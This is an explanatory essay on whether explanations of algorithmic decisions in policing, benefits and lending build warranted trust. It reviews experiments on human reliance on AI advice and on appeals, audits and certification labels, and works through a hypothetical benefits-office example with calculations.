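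*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on explanations of the recommendations that police software gives to members of the public. The second experiment, with 1,005 participants, included explanations that told people specifically how to get the result they wanted. Every kind of explanation increased trust and also affected trust-related behaviour, which most of these studies do not measure. The researchers suggest that people may respond to a government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains.

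That result is encouraging for a police force but worrying for an auditor, because if an explanation's content hardly matters, an inaccurate one might persuade people as well as an accurate one. Slack and colleagues, for example, obtained misleading explanations from LIME and SHAP.

### Warranted trust

An institution should aim for warranted trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is. People with warranted trust accept correct decisions and challenge wrong ones. Surveys of the public cannot measure it, because measuring it requires knowing which decisions were correct.

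In a hypothetical example, a benefits office starts sending an explanation with each decision. People used to accept 80% of correct decisions and 40% of wrong ones, and now they accept 90% and 60%. Trust has risen in both cases, but the gap between the two rates, which measures how well people tell correct decisions from wrong ones, has fallen from 40 percentage points to 30.

Suppose the office makes 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong.

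| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions that people accept | 720 | 810 |
| Correct decisions that people challenge | 180 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions that people accept | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions that people challenge | 60 | 40 |
| Overall acceptance | 76% | 87% |

The office would probably call this a success, since overall acceptance has risen by 11 points and it has 90 fewer unfounded challenges to handle. But 20 more people now accept a wrong decision. The explanation does net harm if leaving one error unchallenged is more than 4.5 times as bad as one unfounded challenge (90 divided by 20). That could easily be true for someone who loses her only income.

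The reliability of the system also matters. If p is the share of decisions that are correct, the change in the share of decisions that people respond to correctly is

0.10p − 0.20(1 − p) = 0.30p − 0.20

The explanation improves people's responses overall only if the office is right more than two thirds of the time. The same explanation would improve responses at an office that is right 90% of the time and worsen them at one that is right 60% of the time.

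The explanation in this example has mainly made people more willing to accept decisions, whether correct or wrong. Psychologists distinguish that willingness from the ability to tell two things apart, which they often measure with a statistic called d′. Here, d′ for telling correct decisions from wrong ones falls slightly, from about 1.09 to 1.03. Evidence that helped claimants tell the difference might look worse in a survey of overall acceptance. Suppose claimants saw the facts the office had used and still accepted 80% of correct decisions, but accepted 20% of wrong ones instead of 40%. Overall acceptance would fall from 76% to 74%, but the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong decisions would widen from 40 points to 60.

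### Explanations of wrong advice

Experiments with known right answers suggest that the invented office's problem is real. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions like those used in law school admissions. An AI system advised the participants, who earned more if they gave more correct answers. Each condition of each task had around 100 people. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases that supported the recommendation.

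On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted phrases were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

The averages hid two opposite effects. An explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, so the researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less. The same ability may protect an official who knows a case well, but a claimant who has never seen the benefit rules probably lacks it.

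Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. On the logic questions, 63% found the AI useful when it gave expert-written explanations, compared with 45% when it showed only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with doubtful recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer. The participants were paid online workers judging short texts, so the exact figures will not carry over to a benefits office, though the general pattern may well do so.

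Two reviews together suggest that explanations are better at increasing trust than at directing it to the right decisions. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments on performance and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Explanations made no detectable difference to that performance.

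There are fewer experiments on agents. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and people could take part in both stages. Their involvement helped in some cases, but they too readily trusted plausible plans that were wrong. A manager reviewing PR-2048 would face the same difficulty, because a plan based on a stale alert can look sensible.

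### Appeals, audits and the full record

An explanation comes from the institution that made the decision, while an appeal, an independent audit or access to the full record gives people some way to check that institution. Each of these might therefore increase warranted trust more than an explanation does. Researchers have studied appeals to some extent, audits very little, and full reconstructions hardly at all.

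*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys in which people judged short descriptions of decisions companies had made by algorithm. Notices and impact statements, which many proposed rules require, did not generally make the decisions seem more legitimate. The chance to appeal helped when the outcome was bad, but most of the benefit disappeared if the algorithm had used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or a person's race. It is reassuring that the chance to appeal did not lead people to overlook a serious defect they knew about.

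In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of an explanation, a human overseer and a right to contest the decision. They showed 267 people descriptions of a loan procedure that included or omitted each of these. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either judgement, though some results suggested that it made the procedure seem less consistent and more open to bias.

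That finding should worry institutions that rely on a human signature to reassure the public. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that people considered a mixed process fairer than a fully automated one. This is less surprising if, as Lyons and colleagues suggest, people want influence over the result, because an overseer the applicant never meets doesn't give her any influence.

The evidence on appeals is also mixed. Yurrita and colleagues found that people could rate their voice and influence low even when the procedure included an appeal. They also cite an experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of several appeal designs made an algorithmic system seem fairer. One possible reason for the difference is that Yurrita's participants only read about a right to contest. A description of an appeal process does not show whether appeals ever succeed, so an institution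 that rejected every appeal could gain as much from the description as one that corrected its mistakes.

The nearest evidence on audits comes from a study of certification labels. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues reported that a label increased trust in AI and willingness to use it in a survey of 302 people. Participants saw a label, not an auditor's findings about a particular decision, so the result shows that people value outside approval but doesn't show that they can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

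Even professionals may need more than access to the record. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), Marijn Janssen and colleagues tested how well people made decisions with the help of algorithms. Experienced participants still missed some of the algorithms' mistakes, and the researchers concluded that being able to understand and trace a decision is not enough to prevent wrong decisions. They recommend training decision-makers. A claimant who receives a 40,000-token trace will usually need expert help too.

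No published experiment appears to have given people a full reconstruction of a decision and measured whether they became better at telling correct decisions from wrong ones. Such an experiment could use closed cases in which an appeal body has already established the correct outcome. Participants would receive the original decision letter alone, the letter with an explanation, the full record with an adviser to interpret it, or an independent auditor's finding. The researchers would count how many correct and wrong decisions each group challenged.

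The number of participants needed may be one reason why nobody has done this. Reliably detecting a change as large as the invented office's, where the gap narrows from 40 points to 30, would take about 570 people in each of four groups (correct and wrong decisions, with and without the explanation) if each person judged one case. That is about 2,300 people to compare a single explanation with none. Asking the same people whether they trust the system would add only one question to a questionnaire.
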